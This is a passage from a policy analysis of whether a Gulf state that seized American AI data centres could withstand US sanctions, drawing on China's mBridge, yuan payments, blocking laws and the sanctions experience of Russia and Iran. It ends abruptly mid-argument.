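A host could use yuan to buy almost anything made in China, including machinery, medicine and cars. It could also buy much of the equipment in a data centre, such as transformers, cooling systems and Chinese AI chips. Chinese manufacturers have to pay wages and taxes in yuan, so most could easily accept it. Yet most of China's own goods trade still uses other currencies. The People's Bank of China's *人民币国际化报告（2025）* (2025) puts the yuan's share at 27.2% in 2024 and 28.1% in the first half of 2025.

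Food would be harder to buy with yuan, because an Indian rice exporter or an Australian wheat farmer has little use for them and would want them exchanged first. Yuan held in Hong Kong can buy other currencies quite freely, but a bank has to make the exchange, and the banks that do most of this business there also deal in dollars.

China's capital controls further limit what the host could do with its savings. China has let companies change yuan into other currencies for ordinary trade since 1996, and in 2009 it began to let them settle that trade in yuan, but it still restricts movements of investment money. An importer can pay for pumps, but a sovereign fund that had bought $20 billion of Chinese government bonds might need official approval, formally or in effect, to take the money out quickly. mBridge does not get round these controls. The BIS designed it so that central banks could manage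 exchange rates and capital flows on the ledger as they do elsewhere.

A Gulf state that moved its reserves into yuan before a takeover would be safer from an American freeze but more exposed to a Chinese one. China has less reason than the United States to freeze those reserves over American chips, but it would gain leverage over the state in disagreements about oil prices, Iran or anything else.

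### Could Washington stop an mBridge payment?

Some commentators treat mBridge as immune to sanctions because the United States does not control it. They are largely right about the ledger, because its validators belong to five monetary authorities outside the United States and no American company can switch them off.

Washington could still act against mBridge by threatening its users. In November 2024 OFAC warned foreign banks that joining SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, could expose them to sanctions. OFAC didn't need access to SPFS to do this, and it could issue the same warning about connections to an Emirati bank on mBridge, or sanction mBridge's administrator.

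The banks in the 2022 pilot show how effective such a threat might be. Only one of the five banks representing the UAE, First Abu Dhabi Bank, was Emirati. The others were the local arms of HSBC, Standard Chartered, Bank of China and ICBC. All five of the mainland Chinese participants were large state-owned or state-backed banks with branches in New York. According to Kim, mBridge has since grown to 49 commercial banks, 21 of them from outside China. Some of the newcomers may do little business in dollars, but the biggest banks do a great deal.

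Standard Chartered has particular reason to be careful, because in 2019 it agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, largely over Iranian business at its Dubai branch. If Washington blocked First Abu Dhabi Bank, Standard Chartered would be very unlikely to accept e-CNY from it, even if the payment travelled on a different ledger.

The refusal would come in step 4. mBridge marks each payment as a pass or a fail after the banks have made their own checks, and the BIS's rules require each bank to follow the laws that apply to it. Chinese law does not require Bank of China to obey an American blocking order. But the bank could lose its dollar accounts if it ignored one, so it might reject the payment anyway.

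Banks in Hong Kong have already made this choice. OFAC put Carrie Lam, then head of the territory's government, on its blocking list in August 2020. Three months later she said that she kept piles of cash at home and had no bank account, even though her salary was in Hong Kong dollars, her government supervised the banks and Beijing supported her.

Payments in e-CNY over mBridge are much harder for Washington to see, which lowers a bank's risk of punishment. A bank in Shenzhen might take a small risk for a good customer if no American bank would ever handle the payment. But the transaction leaves other evidence, such as invoices, shipping records and employees who know about it. According to Kim, a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2026 reported that Iran had used yuan payment systems for most of its oil sales to China. A country as large and closely watched as the UAE could probably keep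 scattered payments secret, but not billions of dollars a month.

A better way for China to make mBridge useful to a sanctioned host would be to connect a small bank that has no dollar accounts to lose, much as it has used Bank of Kunlun for trade with Iran. The People's Bank would supply that bank with e-CNY, and Chinese exporters and refineries would open accounts there. Washington could sanction the bank with little effect. It could still threaten the exporters, many of which sell to the United States, but it would have to find and pursue them one at a time.

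The UAE would need the People's Bank of China's approval and one Chinese bank willing to deal with it. That bank could handle many of the same payments through CIPS, but with mBridge the host could avoid SWIFT and any intermediary bank.

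## What Russia and Iran received, and whether China would do more for a Gulf host

Russia and Iran are full members of both BRICS and the SCO, and both are under heavy US sanctions. China has kept trading with them, but its largest banks have mostly avoided this business. Much of the trade has therefore gone through small banks and middlemen, who charge for the risk. A Gulf host could probably expect similar treatment. China does more business with the Gulf than with Iran, but it has much more to lose in the United States than in the Gulf.

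### Russia's turn to the yuan

After Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022 and cut its main banks off from dollars and euros, Russian companies turned to the yuan. By 2024 it accounted for nearly half of the country's foreign trade payments, according to Meduza's *Russia’s plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. The yuan had also become the most traded currency on the Moscow Exchange and had overtaken the dollar in Russian bank deposits. China's exports to Russia rose from about $68 billion in 2021 to $111 billion in 2023. Up to that point, Russia's experience looked like good evidence that a Gulf host could manage without dollars.

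On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the Treasury sanction any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base. At first that base meant mainly sanctioned companies in fields such as technology, construction and manufacturing. The Treasury could close the bank's American correspondent accounts or freeze its property without having to show that the bank knew what the payment was for. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition to cover everyone blocked under its main Russian sanctions order, including Sberbank and VTB, the country's two largest banks. After that, a Chinese bank risked sanctions by accepting almost any transfer from a large Russian bank, even if the payment was for ordinary goods such as shoes.

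The threat worked even though few banks were punished. Within two months of the signing, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional lender that many Russian importers relied on, stopped handling Russian payments. Russian newspapers reported that some of China's biggest state banks, including ICBC, were rejecting transfers from sanctioned Russian banks. Other banks held payments for weeks, froze them or sent them back.

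China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier, but they recovered, and the 2024 total was a record of about $115 billion. In 2025 they fell by roughly a tenth, partly because Russia raised charges on imported cars. The order therefore made trade slower and more expensive but did not come close to ending it.

Middlemen's commissions rose from almost nothing to several percent, and some reached 6%, according to press reports from 2024. Yuan also ran short. In early September 2024 the overnight interest rate on yuan in Moscow passed 200% a year, and Sberbank's chief executive said the bank could no longer lend in the currency. Russia ran short even though it sold more to China than it bought. The UAE buys much more from China than it sells, so its shortage could be worse.

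### The routes that replaced the big banks

Small banks near the Russian border took on some of the payments. The EU blacklisted two of them, in the towns of Heihe and Suifenhe, in July 2025. Some Russian companies resorted to barter, and others paid in cryptocurrency. Many used payment agents, who can match debts that run in opposite directions:

1. A Russian factory owes a toolmaker in Shenzhen 10 million yuan. It pays an agent in Moscow the same value in roubles, plus a commission.
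2. A refinery in Shandong, a province in eastern China, owes a Russian oil company 10 million yuan. The agent's partner in China arranges for the refinery to pay the toolmaker instead.
3. The agent gives the factory's roubles to the oil company.

Both sellers have now been paid without any money crossing a border. Arrangements like this may help explain a surprising change in how Russia gets paid. By late 2026 the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had halved from its peak to 22%, Meduza reports. Russian companies were receiving 69% of their export revenue from Asia in roubles, according to Bank of Russia figures in Charter'97's *Bloomberg* (2026).

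Russia did not go back to the dollar, although Meduza calls the yuan plan a failure. Ma (2026) reports in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* that China and Russia settle most of their trade in their own currencies. But this has not given Russia dependable access to Chinese banks. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, complained in June 2026 that payments now had to pass through extra intermediary banks, which often rejected them without a detailed explanation. Firms that arrange payments to China told Bloomberg that some routes still worked but that none was certain.

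The UAE could not settle all of its trade with China by matching debts. In 2024, Chinese buyers owed Emirati sellers about $36 billion, and Emirati buyers owed Chinese suppliers about $66 billion. Perfect matching would cover a little over half of Emirati purchases, and someone would have to supply yuan for the other $30 billion. Saudi Arabia, which sells China more than it buys, could in principle cover all its purchases this way.

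### Iran's oil and what it buys

Iran has depended on Chinese buyers for longer. In 2025 China bought more than 80% of the oil Iran shipped, an average of 1.4 million barrels a day, according to data from the tracking company Kpler cited in *US blockade cuts Iran oil exports, squeezing Chinese crude buyers*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The main customers are "teapots", independent refineries with about a fifth of China's refining capacity. Fortune (2026) explains that teapots typically depend less on the American financial system than the big state refiners do, and that paying in yuan makes their purchases harder for US authorities to see.

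A refinery usually pays yuan to a front company, often in Hong Kong, that works for an Iranian exchange house. An Iranian importer then gives the exchange house rials, and the front company uses the yuan to pay the importer's Chinese supplier. Much of the oil money therefore never reaches Iran. Some of it pays Chinese contractors for construction work there, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had received up to $8.4 billion this way in 2024.

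In November 2026 OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and managers. The Treasury said much of Iran's remaining foreign trade depended on the networks it was targeting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026). Such networks can evidently survive for years, but they need constant rebuilding as the Treasury identifies the firms and people in them.

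Chinese banks of any size can take part if they have little to lose. BlackSeaNews' *WSJ*, a second-hand Ukrainian account of another Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an obscure Chinese bank that became a hub for billions of dollars in hidden payments involving Russia and Iran. A similar arrangement would make mBridge useful to a sanctioned Gulf state.

Other countries can occasionally use yuan to trade with Iran as well. India has paid for some Iranian crude in yuan through the Shanghai branch of ICICI, an Indian bank, according to a newspaper column summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *US sanctions have India cornered. BRICS charts an escape route*. The column also mentions temporary American waivers, so Washington may have allowed these purchases.

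#### The discount and the UN sanctions

Iran pays for this access mainly by selling its oil at a discount. In late 2025, its main export grade, Iranian Light, sold for at least $8 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. On 1.4 million barrels a day, an $8 discount costs Iran about $4 billion a year, before middlemen take their share.

UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and cargo inspections, but not a ban on oil sales. China and Russia refused to recognise them. The rial fell to a record low and the EU reimposed its own oil and banking sanctions. But Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil, so China's refusal to comply mattered more to Iran's oil trade than the UN vote.

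#### War and blockade

The war of 2026 reduced Iran's exports as sanctions had not. The United States first blockaded Iranian shipping in April. Exports rose during an interim peace deal, but the United States reimposed sanctions in early July and the blockade on 13 July.

| Period | Chinese imports of Iranian oil (barrels a day) | Iranian Light compared with Brent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 million on average | $8 or more below, late in the year |
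| June 2026 | 785,000 | $1 below, for July delivery |
| July 2026 | About 823,000 | About $3 below |
| August 2026, to the 21st | 534,000 | $3 below, then up to $2 above |

The June price comes from IranOilGas Network's *Iranian oil discounts widen as Chinese teapots buying slows*, and the other 2026 figures come from The Jerusalem Post. The August premium did little to help Iran, because it reflected how few cargoes were left to sell.

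Iranian exports fell to zero in September, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Flows Rise to Average 81% of Pre-war Rate in September* (2026), a Reuters report. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that, as of early November, no Iranian-linked tanker still broadcasting its position in the Gulf had shown signs of loading since 17 September. Tankers can switch off their transmitters, so some oil may have left undetected.

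The economist Brooks (2026) argues in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* that the blockade is stopping Iran's oil exports. China's crude imports in late November were about 2 million barrels a day below their pre-war level, which Brooks says is what Iran used to export. The drop may not all be Iranian oil, because Kpler's figure for China's Iranian purchases was only 1.4 million barrels a day, and the other Gulf producers were also exporting about 1.5 million barrels a day less crude in September than before the war. But tanker data also suggest that the blockade is holding.

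Chinese refiners responded by looking for other suppliers. One bought Brazilian crude in August, and others looked at Iraqi oil. Even during the interim deal, when Iran had oil to sell, AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reported that they were buying cheaper barrels from Iraq, Qatar and the UAE. China does not appear to have tried to break the blockade, even though it was losing its own supply. A Gulf host could therefore count on Chinese refineries to want its oil at a good price, but it would have to get the oil to them.

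### How well the two cases fit a Gulf state

Iran after 2018 is a better guide than Russia to what might happen if the United States acted alone. That year President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions over European objections. The French energy company Total still withdrew from a large Iranian gas project. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

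Chinese companies were almost as cautious. The state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation took over Total's share of the gas project, then pulled out in 2019. Bank of Kunlun, which had already lost its dollar accounts over Iran, stopped taking Iranian payments for a time in late 2018 and then limited itself largely to payments for goods that American sanctions did not cover. Chinese purchases of Iranian oil fell steeply in 2019 and took roughly two or three years to recover. The trade of 2025 grew out of long practice that a Gulf host would not have when it started.

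A Gulf host would have some advantages over Iran. It has far more money, if it can access those funds, and better relations with Asian buyers. A commission of 3% to 6% on the UAE's $66 billion of Chinese imports would cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is painful but bearable. Gulf oil producers also learned to move tankers with their transmitters off in 2026, to avoid Iranian attacks, according to gCaptain.

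But the UAE has been one of the most useful middlemen for Russia and Iran. In August 2026, when the Treasury moved against Banque Misr's Emirati branches, OFAC also sanctioned the manager of the Dubai branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, as Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new economic sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports. If the UAE were the target, it would need another middleman like Dubai. Hong Kong, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan could each fill part of that role, but the Treasury is watching such places. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* announces sanctions on a bank in Turkey for giving Iran access to international banking.

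Aviation is another large difference between Russia and the UAE. In 2022 Russian airlines kept more than 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies, and they could keep flying many of them on domestic routes. Emirates, Dubai's main airline, has no domestic routes, so all its routes take its aircraft abroad, where a lessor can seize them, a fuel supplier can refuse payment or a mechanic can refuse to work on them. The US government warned in March 2022 that anyone servicing listed Russian-operated Boeings abroad could be breaking American export law. The aviation industry says it supports about 27% of Dubai's economy. Chinese banks could pay for Chinese spare parts, but not for parts that only Boeing or General Electric makes.

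Russia and Iran are also poor models for the UAE because of its workforce. Most of the people who endured inflation and shortages in Russia and Iran were citizens with nowhere else to go, while foreign workers in the UAE, who send home roughly $40 billion a year, could leave. Yuan would help an Indian nurse in Abu Dhabi send money home only if an Indian bank would exchange them for rupees. Saudi Arabia is less exposed because it has more citizens and large domestic air routes, so the Russian experience applies somewhat better there than in the UAE.

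So trade with China could keep machinery and consumer goods arriving in either country, but it would do less for Dubai's business as a place where foreigners bank, change planes and find work.

### What China would gain by helping

#### Chips

If Chinese companies could use the seized compute, they would get the kind of advanced American chips that export controls are meant to deny them. The first 200 MW at Stargate UAE would help them somewhat, and the full gigawatt would help any Chinese AI lab a great deal.

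The value of the 200 MW looks small compared with the trade China would put at risk. By industry estimates, an AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, so 200 MW would cost about $10 billion. China exported about $420 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, or about $10 billion every nine days. The comparison understates the chips' value to China, which cannot buy all of them freely at any price. But Chinese companies can already rent Nvidia chips in other countries, often legally, and seized chips would lose value quickly without American parts, software support or replacements.

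China could also get much of the benefit without a seizure if the host secretly let Chinese companies use the machines. Beijing would then have good reason to discourage an open seizure that would end the arrangement.

#### Oil

Oil is a stronger reason for China to help. Before the war, Saudi Arabia and the UAE supplied about a fifth of China's imported crude, and the loss of Iranian oil has made them more important. If US sanctions scared off other buyers, China's small independent refiners would be keen to buy Emirati or Saudi crude at a discount, as they did with Iranian crude.

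China would not have to defend the host to get that oil, though, because the host would be desperate to sell and would accept a lower price. Beijing's interest in Gulf oil makes continued trade likely, but it gives China little reason to lend the host money or confront Washington on its behalf.

#### American standing

A successful takeover would embarrass the United States and make other governments doubt that it can control the compute it exports. China might welcome that and could present its own AI systems as a safer choice.

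China also wants host governments to leave its investments abroad alone. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing protested, then blocked exports from Nexperia's plants in China. It let shipments resume in early November, and the Dutch suspended their order later that month. If China publicly supported an Emirati seizure of American servers, governments that wanted control of a Chinese-owned port or factory could cite that support. Beijing would more likely criticise the American sanctions without endorsing the seizure.

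### What China would risk

The Treasury could cut off one of China's large banks but has so far been reluctant to do so. In August 2026 it sanctioned dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong over Iran but not the major banks, apparently to avoid a wider confrontation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*. It did sanction VTB again, this time for helping Iran, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*. But VTB was already under American sanctions and had little access to the US financial system left to lose.

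This restraint means China's biggest banks could take more risk than they seem to. ICBC could probably handle a few Gulf payments without losing its dollar accounts, because cutting off the world's largest bank by assets would also hurt American companies and markets. But no compliance officer wants to test that. Washington might also be less restrained over AI chips than over oil. It has tried for years to keep advanced chips from China, so a Chinese bank that financed their capture would be an obvious target.

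Congress has also given the president another way to put pressure on China. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which became law on 18 September 2026, authorises tariffs of up to 100% on certain countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026). IEEPA does not provide this tariff power. A similar statute aimed at buyers of a Gulf host's oil would take time to pass, but it would threaten even Chinese exporters that had never sold anything to the Gulf.

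Beijing's talks with Washington are another reason for caution. Presidents Trump and Xi planned to meet in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, according to Balkan Green Energy News, and Chinese officials still appeal to what the two leaders agreed, though with growing irritation. In November, after the State Department sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba, China's commerce ministry complained that the escalation departed from the leaders' "important consensus" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026)). A takeover during good relations would come at a bad time for Beijing, but China would have less to lose by helping a Gulf host if relations had already broken down.

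China's ties with Iran are a weaker objection. Iran has attacked both Gulf states and might resent Chinese money going to them. But China has dealt with both sides for years, and it helped Saudi Arabia and Iran restore relations in 2023. Iran might also be friendlier to a Gulf state that had just broken with Washington.

No treaty obliges China to defend a Gulf host, since its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. China calls its relations with the UAE and Saudi Arabia "comprehensive strategic partnerships", but it uses the same term for its relations with Iran. Three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, it declared that its friendship with Russia had "no limits", yet Chinese banks still returned Russian payments. The conduct of Chinese banks is therefore a better guide for a Gulf host than the terms Chinese leaders use for the relationship.

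### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets it freeze the property of people and organisations that help to impose discriminatory measures on China or its citizens, and bar them from doing business there. Rules issued in March 2025 added procedures for applying the law. China used these powers twice that year against companies from third countries. In August it barred dealings with two Lithuanian banks after the EU blacklisted Chinese banks in Heihe and Suifenhe. In October it did the same to five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder that it accused of helping a US investigation, but it suspended that measure a month later.

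For a Gulf host, the commerce ministry's blocking rules of 2021 are more relevant. They apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country, and American secondary sanctions over trade with the UAE would fit that description. The ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with the foreign law. The rules also allow, but do not require, the government to support companies that suffer serious losses as a result.

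#### The order of May 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce left its blocking rules unused for more than five years. The United States sanctioned four independent Chinese refineries over Iranian oil in 2025, according to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026), and the ministry issued no order. On 24 April 2026 OFAC added the Dalian refinery of Hengli Petrochemical, one of China's largest private refiners. It warned that foreign banks doing business with the refineries could also face sanctions, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*. Eight days later the ministry forbade compliance with the US sanctions on all five refineries.

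Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese people and companies, foreigners in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms, regardless of those firms' global policies. Violators risk warnings and fines, and anyone harmed by their compliance with the American sanctions can sue them for damages. A Chinese bank could therefore be held liable in a Chinese court if it closed Hengli's account to comply with OFAC sanctions, but could lose access to dollar clearing in New York if it kept the account open.

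Chinese regulators seem to have resolved this conflict partly in New York's favour. Within a week of the order, the financial regulator had advised China's largest banks to suspend new yuan loans to the five refineries, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026) adds that the advice was verbal and that the regulator told the banks not to call in existing loans. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, which relied on unnamed sources.

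If the report is right, it is the best available evidence on what a Gulf host could expect from China. The commerce ministry publicly defended the refineries while the financial regulator privately protected the banks. Both policies served China's interests. Hengli was also a large Chinese employer, and a Chinese bank would have much less reason to stand by an Emirati importer.

The blocking order may still have helped. In August The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* cited a Wall Street Journal report naming Hengli as the main importer of sanctioned Iranian crude. A source at another refinery told Reuters that sanctioned plants had kept processing Iranian oil. They had also done so in 2025, before any blocking order, so it is hard to tell how much the order helped.

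A bank could avoid helping a host even if China issued a similar blocking order for Gulf trade. Fortune notes that a bank can apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship. It can also turn down an Emirati customer by citing credit risk or missing documents rather than sanctions. China could use the order to punish a bank for openly obeying OFAC, but could not easily make banks willing to take the business.

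#### Newer powers

Two regulations from April 2026 go further. The first lets the Chinese government forbid people to help carry out foreign measures that it considers an improper use of jurisdiction. The penalties include fines and possible criminal liability, according to Reed Smith, and Debevoise notes that the regulation may apply outside China. The government first used it in May, against an EU inquiry into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The second regulation limits the collection of information about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

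The supply-chain regulation could be more useful to a Gulf host. It gives Chinese companies a legal reason to withhold the invoices and customer records that American investigators and cautious banks need to trace hidden payments. In June, Vice-Premier He Lifeng promised a further legal shield for China's financial sector, according to *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions* (Ma, 2026). If the shield covered banks' losses from secondary sanctions, large banks might become bolder. A law that only forbade them to comply with the sanctions would leave them in the same position as in May.

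### Rare earths

China's most effective weapon against American pressure has been its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks some car factories abroad had to stop work. In October it announced much broader controls that covered even some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material.

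Washington made concessions in a truce that the two governments agreed to at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American officials had usually treated such controls as national security measures that they would not trade away. So China could in principle use rare earths to persuade Washington to soften sanctions on a Gulf host, which has no leverage of its own that works as quickly.

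China has used these metals to defend itself, but there is no clear case of it using them to defend a partner. It did not use them for Russia when Executive Order 14114 frightened Chinese banks, and it does not appear to have used them for Iran when the blockade cut off China's own oil. China restricted exports to 56 American companies in June 2026 in retaliation for a US blacklist of Chinese firms with alleged military links, according to PressTV's *China sanctions 56 US companies in retaliation for military-linked blacklist* (2026).

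Cutting off mineral supplies also becomes less effective each time China does it. Each interruption gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, which take years to build but then permanently reduce China's advantage. Beijing will want that advantage for its own disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and access to chips. Using it to help a rich Gulf monarchy that had hosted American troops until very recently would leave China with less leverage in those disputes.

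China would be most likely to restrict rare-earth exports in a way that helped the host if the US Treasury made the mistake of sanctioning a major Chinese bank for taking Emirati payments. Beijing would then have its own dispute with Washington and might impose the restrictions within days. The host would benefit while the dispute lasted. But China would be bargaining for its bank, and it could accept a settlement that restored the bank's dollar accounts and left the sanctions on the host in place.

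## How long a Gulf host could hold out

If Washington froze most of the UAE's reserves and scared off foreign banks, the country could keep up its normal foreign payments for about a month. With severe rationing, it might last two or three months. mBridge would add a few days to a few weeks at current average flows.

These estimates come from a simple formula for holding time, which is how long a host could go on making essential foreign payments after retaliation begins:

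T = R / (N − A)

A host could hold out for R / (N − A) months, where R is its usable reserves (the foreign assets it could still spend), N is what it has to pay abroad each month, and A is the part of N that it can pay without dollars. A host with $60 billion in usable reserves and $20 billion in monthly payments abroad, $5 billion of which it can make without dollars, would last four months. If A were as large as N, the host could hold out indefinitely because it would not need to spend its reserves.

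The formula leaves out new dollar income. That is reasonable after a freeze, when American banks would block dollar payments for oil on their way to Abu Dhabi. But under a narrow penalty, the formula would greatly underestimate how long the host could hold out.

### The inputs

The UAE has less to spend than it had before the war. Its central bank held $298 billion in foreign assets at the end of February 2026 and 931.4 billion dirhams ($254 billion) at the end of June, according to the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد's *5.593 تريليون درهم أصول البنوك بنهاية يونيو 2026* (2026). Those assets rose 3.8% in June, so they must have been about $244 billion at the end of May, 18% less than three months earlier. The drop came while Washington was on the UAE's side, and some of it may reflect changes in government and bank deposits rather than war spending.

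No Emirati agency appears to publish a figure for essential foreign payments, so N is an estimate. The UAE imported about $39 billion of non-oil goods a month in 2024, or about $22 billion excluding goods that its traders re-export. Adding the roughly $3 billion a month that foreign workers send home gives $25 billion a month for something like normal life. Under strict rationing, with imports of food, medicine and spare parts but few cars or phones, $10 billion a month is a plausible guess. Neither figure includes foreign debts or money that frightened residents try to move abroad.

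The size of A depends on which report about mBridge is right. Wu put the platform's total at 600 billion yuan up to late June 2026, which implies about 17 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) a month in the first half of the year. But 朱 (2026), in *突破6000亿元！中国银行接连落地多笔百亿级“货币桥”跨境交易*, attributes the same 600 billion to Bank of China alone. If 朱 is right, the whole platform carried more, and the slowdown that Wu's figure implies may never have happened. The busiest month on record, December 2025, reached as much as $16 billion. So $2.5 billion is a cautious figure for mBridge's monthly flow, and $16 billion is a very high one.

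Even $2.5 billion is a high estimate of A, because it counts every payment on the platform as the host's. Much of that money doesn't buy food or other supplies for the Gulf. Shanghai Securities News's *数字人民币借“桥”出海提速* (2026) describes a Chinese company repaying 1.3 billion yuan of foreign debt over mBridge and an industrial park moving 500 million yuan to pay for an acquisition. The members are still building a way to settle letters of credit, the bank guarantees that many exporters demand from a risky buyer.

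The host would also need yuan to send. If Chinese buyers paid for all their imports from the UAE in yuan, the UAE would earn about $3 billion worth of yuan a month. Buying more with dirhams would be difficult. On 30 November 2026, China connected its interbank currency market to mBridge so that banks can trade currencies in that market and settle on mBridge's ledger. Ten banks traded about 43 million yuan ($6 million) on the first day, according to 金融界's *工商银行、中国银行等10家银行首批落地外汇交易直通货币桥结算 首日规模约4300万元* (2026). They traded yuan, Hong Kong dollars and Macau patacas, but no dirhams.

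Counting CIPS, China's main yuan clearing system, would not raise A much, because payments through it would draw on the same scarce yuan. CIPS already has far more capacity than the UAE could use. It had 1,853 participants at the end of August 2026, 211 of them direct, according to Economic Daily's *我国跨境支付网络不断织密* (2026).

### Three cases

| Case | Usable reserves | Essential payments a month | Non-dollar payments a month | Holding time |
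|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company blocked | $254 billion | Normal income covers them | Not needed | No practical limit |
| Major banks cut off from dollars | $93 billion to $254 billion | $10 billion to $25 billion | $2.5 billion | 4 months to almost 3 years |
| Reserves frozen, with secondary sanctions | $11 billion to $51 billion | $10 billion to $25 billion | Nothing to $2.5 billion | 2 weeks to 7 months |

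#### One company blocked

If the US Treasury blocked only G42, the UAE would keep selling oil for dollars and its other importers would keep paying their bills. If G42 owed foreign suppliers $1 billion a month, the central bank could in principle cover that for 21 years.

Sanctions might leave G42 short of parts and services within weeks, even while the UAE remained rich. American suppliers could not accept payment for them, whoever made it, and most other suppliers would not want to. A yuan account would help G42 buy Chinese equipment, but the UAE would not need its BRICS, SCO or mBridge ties to survive as a country.

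#### Major banks cut off from dollars

In this case the country's main banks have lost their correspondent accounts in New York, but the central bank still has its $254 billion and could pay for essential imports from its own accounts abroad. With rationed payments, all of mBridge's average flow and no new income, it could do this for 34 months. With normal payments, it would last about 11 months.

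Depositors could shorten that considerably. If they converted a fifth of their dirham demand and savings deposits, they would take about $66 billion. If they also withdrew the roughly $95 billion they hold in foreign currency, and the banks had no foreign assets of their own, only $93 billion would be left, enough for four months of normal payments.

The dirham might be in trouble sooner. Foreign reserves cover 120% of the monetary base, according to موقع 24's *الإمارات.. 120% نسبة تغطية القاعدة النقدية بالاحتياطيات الأجنبية في 2026* (2026). If the central bank sold dollars for dirhams and lent the dirhams back to keep the economy going, reserves would no longer fully cover the base after about $42 billion in sales, or less than two months of normal payments.

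The central bank would also have to replace the banks. They had 5.815 trillion dirhams ($1.58 trillion) in assets at the end of September, according to الاتحاد's *5.81 تريليون درهم إجمالي الأصول المصرفية بنمو 1.3% خلال سبتمبر* (2026), more than six times the central bank's foreign assets in June. A central bank that normally deals with a few dozen banks would have to decide which of many thousands of invoices to pay. But smaller Emirati banks might keep their dollar accounts, and foreign banks might still collect oil revenue for the UAE. If enough of that money arrived, the country could hold out for years.

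#### Reserves frozen, with secondary sanctions

A freeze of 90% would leave about $25 billion, enough for one month of normal life or two and a half months under rationing. The shortest estimate, two weeks, assumes that the central bank stores its $11 billion of gold at home and can spend nothing else. The longest assumes a freeze of 80%, rationing from the first day and full use of mBridge's average flow.

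All these figures assume that the government stops people from converting dirhams starting on the day of the freeze. If it waited even a few days, depositors could take most of the $25 billion.

The next table starts from the 90% freeze with normal payments and no help from non-dollar channels, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Holding time |
|---|---|
| None | 30 days |
| The host uses all of mBridge's average flow ($2.5 billion a month) | 34 days |
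| The host sells 3 million barrels of oil a day for yuan, at $60 a barrel | 39 days |
| The freeze reaches 80% of reserves | 61 days |
| The host rations imports to $10 billion a month | 76 days |
| The host uses all of mBridge's busiest month ($16 billion a month) | 85 days |
| The freeze reaches only half of reserves | 152 days |

The amount in the row for mBridge's busiest month would let the UAE hold out indefinitely under rationing. To move that much, the UAE would need $16 billion worth of yuan every month, more than five times what it could earn from its present sales to China, and would have to push every other user off the platform. It would have neither plenty of yuan nor willing banks, so the row shows only what a system of that size could do for a country that had both.

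How long a host could hold out depends mostly on how much of its money Washington can freeze. Reducing the freeze from 90% to 50% adds four months, while mBridge's entire average flow adds about three days. The size of the freeze depends largely on where the central bank keeps its assets and whether European and Asian governments join in. Gold in its own vaults would protect a host better than ties to BRICS, the SCO or mBridge, but would leave it with fewer dollars to defend its peg.

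### The theoretical case for a small alternative

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) makes a serious argument that small alternatives matter far more than their size suggests, which would make non-dollar channels more valuable than these numbers imply. The three economists model a hegemon, a country that can threaten to withhold things that others need, and examine how much damage the threat could do.

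Their model uses a standard assumption about buyers, which is that they can swap one supplier for another with the same degree of difficulty throughout. The symbol σ measures how easy the swap is, and a higher number means easier. If a country loses suppliers that had a share ω of its spending on some imported service, the cost of that service rises by this factor:

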